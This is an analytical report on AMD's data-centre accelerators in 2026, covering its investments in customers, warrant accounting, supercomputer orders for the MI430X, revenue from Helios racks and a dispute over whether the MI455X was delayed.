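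AMD also invests in its customers directly. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, reports that AMD put $1 billion into Meta's latest share offering and committed $5 billion to Anthropic. Unlike the warrants, these investments give AMD shares in return, so they are not a discount if AMD pays a fair price. But the money still helps the customer pay for GPUs. AMD executives have put the revenue from one gigawatt in the double-digit billions of dollars, so Anthropic's 2 GW would cost at least $20 billion, and AMD's investment could cover up to a quarter of that. The $1 billion is small compared with Meta's spending on data centres.

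The warrants already affect AMD's accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD recorded a $1.097 billion change in the value of what it owes customers under them (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). No cash changed hands, but when AMD's share price rises, the promised shares become more valuable and AMD has to count the increase as a cost. AMD leaves out this item and others, such as employees' share-based pay, from its adjusted profit, which was $3.47 billion, compared with $2.43 billion under standard accounting rules. The $1.097 billion is only the change in the promise's value over three months, so it doesn't show how large a rebate OpenAI and Meta have earned so far.

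### Supercomputers for the MI430X

The known buyers of the MI430X are public research institutions. They order far fewer GPUs than AI companies do, but each order is for a specific machine with a known host.

| System | Host | Main purpose | Published size | Published cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | Simulation and AI for science, as successor to the Frontier supercomputer | None | Share of a partnership worth about $1 billion | Delivery in 2028 |
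| Alice Recoque | CEA computing centre near Paris, France | Simulation and AI for European researchers and companies | More than 1 exaFLOPS | About €550 million, including several years of operation | 2027 at the earliest |
| Herder | HLRS computing centre in Stuttgart, Germany | Engineering simulation, increasingly combined with AI | None | Share of a €115 million budget | Second half of 2027 |
| LUMI-AI | CSC computing centre in Kajaani, Finland | AI development and scientific computing | None | €387.8 million contract | Second half of 2027 |

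The costs in the table are hard to compare. The $1 billion for Discovery comes from public and private sources and also pays for Lux, a smaller system with MI355Xs at the same laboratory. Herder's budget dates from 2023 and also covers Hunter, a smaller machine that HLRS installed first for about €15 million. That left roughly €100 million for Herder.

LUMI-AI has the clearest price, but the price of an MI430X can't be worked out from it because the €387.8 million buys a complete supercomputer, including CPUs, storage, networking and installation. Calculating a price per GPU requires the number of GPUs and their share of the bill. To use two invented but not absurd examples, 6,000 GPUs making up 40% of the cost would be about €26,000 each, while 2,500 making up 70% would be about €109,000 each, a fourfold difference. Even the correct average would reflect any discount that AMD or the system's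 builder gave to win a prominent customer.

EuroHPC, the European body that buys supercomputers jointly with member states, is funding LUMI-AI as part of its "AI factories" programme, which gives companies and researchers access to computers for developing AI. This makes the choice of chip somewhat surprising, because a centre that only trained and ran AI models would be better off with the MI455X, which is much faster in FP4. EuroHPC presumably expects LUMI-AI's users to run many simulations too, or to combine the two kinds of work.

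Su described LUMI-AI in November as Europe's next flagship supercomputer and said that the MI430X had been chosen for new systems around the world. These orders matter to AMD's reputation and to the centres' users, but they are small. An exaFLOPS machine like Alice Recoque needs roughly 5,300 MI430Xs, while one gigawatt of Helios racks holds 55 times as many GPUs.

### No named customer for the MI440X

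In its announcements from July to November 2026, AMD named no company that had ordered the MI440X and no manufacturer that planned to build a server with it. AMD left the product out of both its July launch and its August results.

The lack of an announced server maker is more significant than the lack of an announced buyer, because hospitals and banks seldom disclose which accelerators they buy, and AMD might not mention a small order to investors. But those customers need a manufacturer to build the eight-GPU server, and manufacturers normally advertise new models months before they ship. For Helios, AMD named Bull, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro in July, along with the infrastructure companies Sanmina and Wiwynn.

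AMD still seeks business from the companies it had in mind for the MI440X. At the July event, the telecoms company AT&T described how it runs AI on AMD technology in the cloud, on its own premises and on systems cut off from outside networks. AMD has also committed $250 million to Nutanix, whose software many companies use to run their own data centres, according to a headline linked from *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

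In the autumn AMD added another product that overlaps with this market, a reference design called Helion for racks based on the "Venice" CPU. One configuration holds up to 144 CPUs and no GPUs, for cloud companies that run large numbers of AI agents. Another combines CPUs with Instinct GPUs, for companies that want to run models and agents on the same system. Su gave no model number for these GPUs in the published record of her remarks. They could conceivably be the MI440X, but they could just as well be the MI350P, which AMD already sells.

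### How much revenue comes from racks

In November 2025, AMD's management told investors that customers would initially buy the MI450 series mainly as rack-scale systems, according to *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language record of the earnings call. AMD's CEO, Lisa Su, repeated this in February 2026.

Su talked about Helios at length in her opening remarks on the third-quarter call on 3 November 2026, but did not give its share of revenue. AMD's accounts don't show it either, because the company reports one total for its Data Center segment, which combines accelerators with server CPUs, network cards and several other kinds of chip. That total rose from $5.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second and $8.5 billion in the third.

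Su expected revenue from data-centre AI to overtake revenue from server CPUs in the fourth quarter, so AI must have brought in less than half of the $8.5 billion in the third quarter, or under $4.3 billion. Helios contributed less than that, because the AI total includes the MI355X and other older accelerators.

CPUs were also the faster-growing part of the segment. Data Center revenue rose 97% from a year earlier, while sales of server CPUs to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled, as Kovar reports. The rest of the segment, which is mostly AI accelerators, must therefore have grown by less than 97%. AMD began shipping its new GPUs in volume during the quarter, but they were not the main reason for its record results.

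AMD expected that to change quickly. It forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter. If its other segments stayed at $4.8 billion, the Data Center segment would have to bring in about $12.2 billion, with more than half, or at least $6.1 billion, coming from AI. That would be at least $1.8 billion more AI revenue than in the third quarter, and most of the increase would presumably come from Helios.

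The forecast for 2027 depends even more on the racks. AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% that year, and over 80% of that revenue to come from data centres. If the fourth quarter of 2026 goes as planned, AMD's 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion, so the forecast implies at least $75 billion from data centres in 2027. On the November call, an analyst estimated the planned 2027 deployments of AMD GPUs at roughly 3 GW. Su answered that AMD had planned the increase with customers and knew which data centres the GPUs would go to.

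She also acknowledged that demand exceeded supply. AMD needs more wafers, packaging and memory, and its customers need enough land, electricity and money. AMD's inventory had grown from $8.0 billion in March to $11.5 billion by the end of the third quarter, mostly in preparation for data-centre sales. The increase could mean that AMD was about to ship many more racks, or that finished chips were waiting for other parts.

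Investors can't use the future contract revenue AMD reports to check how much of the 14 GW customers have firmly ordered. At the end of March 2026, that figure was only $264 million, even though Meta had signed its binding commitment a month earlier and a gigawatt should bring in at least $10 billion. The figure covers only contracts with an original expected duration of more than a year, and AMD may treat each purchase order under a long agreement as a separate short contract. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that Meta's commitment is worthless.

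AMD doesn't publish the number of Helios racks it has supplied, the price of an MI455X, or any revenue figure for the MI430X. Without these, outsiders can't calculate how much each of the three markets is worth to AMD.

### Was the MI455X late?

In February 2026, SemiAnalysis made the most specific prediction of a delay. It expected AMD to produce engineering samples and a small number of Helios systems in the second half of the year. It did not expect mass production, or customers' first tokens for real users, until the second quarter of 2027. SemiAnalysis blamed manufacturing problems. AMD denied the delay and repeated that Helios was on schedule for the second half of 2026.

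Both sides expected some systems to ship in 2026, but they disagreed about how many and whether customers could do useful work with them.

On 23 July AMD said Helios was in production. Meta had begun testing its own workloads on the system, and OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter. SemiAnalysis was still critical that month and blamed the rack's design for a slow start.

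On 3 November Su told investors that AMD had started "shipping MI455X in volume" in the third quarter. She said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them. If so, OpenAI was on or slightly ahead of the schedule it gave in July. Su expected shipments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and other manufacturers began to deliver systems. Supermicro's systems followed in November.

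Meta said in late October that its first AMD racks were running, according to Wheatley. He calls them "Helion" racks but probably means Helios, since AMD did not expect the first Helion systems to ship until the fourth quarter.

The racks reached customers in the half-year that AMD had promised, and five large companies were using them at least five months before SemiAnalysis expected real use to begin. It is still unclear whether "workloads" meant a service for the public or only internal tests, and Su did not say how much of the work was for paying users.

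The evidence on volume is less clear. AMD hasn't defined "in volume", and the revenue figures suggest a modest start. If a gigawatt brings in at least $10 billion, third-quarter AI revenue of at most $4.3 billion corresponds to less than 0.43 GW, even if all of it came from Helios, which is unrealistic. Su described production of the MI450 series and Helios as still at an early stage. SemiAnalysis could therefore be partly right if most racks reach customers after the spring of 2027. AMD's fourth-quarter results will be a better test, because its forecast requires a sharp increase in AI revenue several months before SemiAnalysis expected mass production.

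AMD's schedule for the MI430X has not yet been tested in this way. In July 2026 AMD wrote that the chip was already "powering" the next wave of exascale-class supercomputers, although it was not due until 2027. Herder and LUMI-AI are due in the second half of that year, so even a delay of a few months could hold them up. Such a delay is less likely to affect Discovery, which Oak Ridge does not expect to be delivered until 2028.
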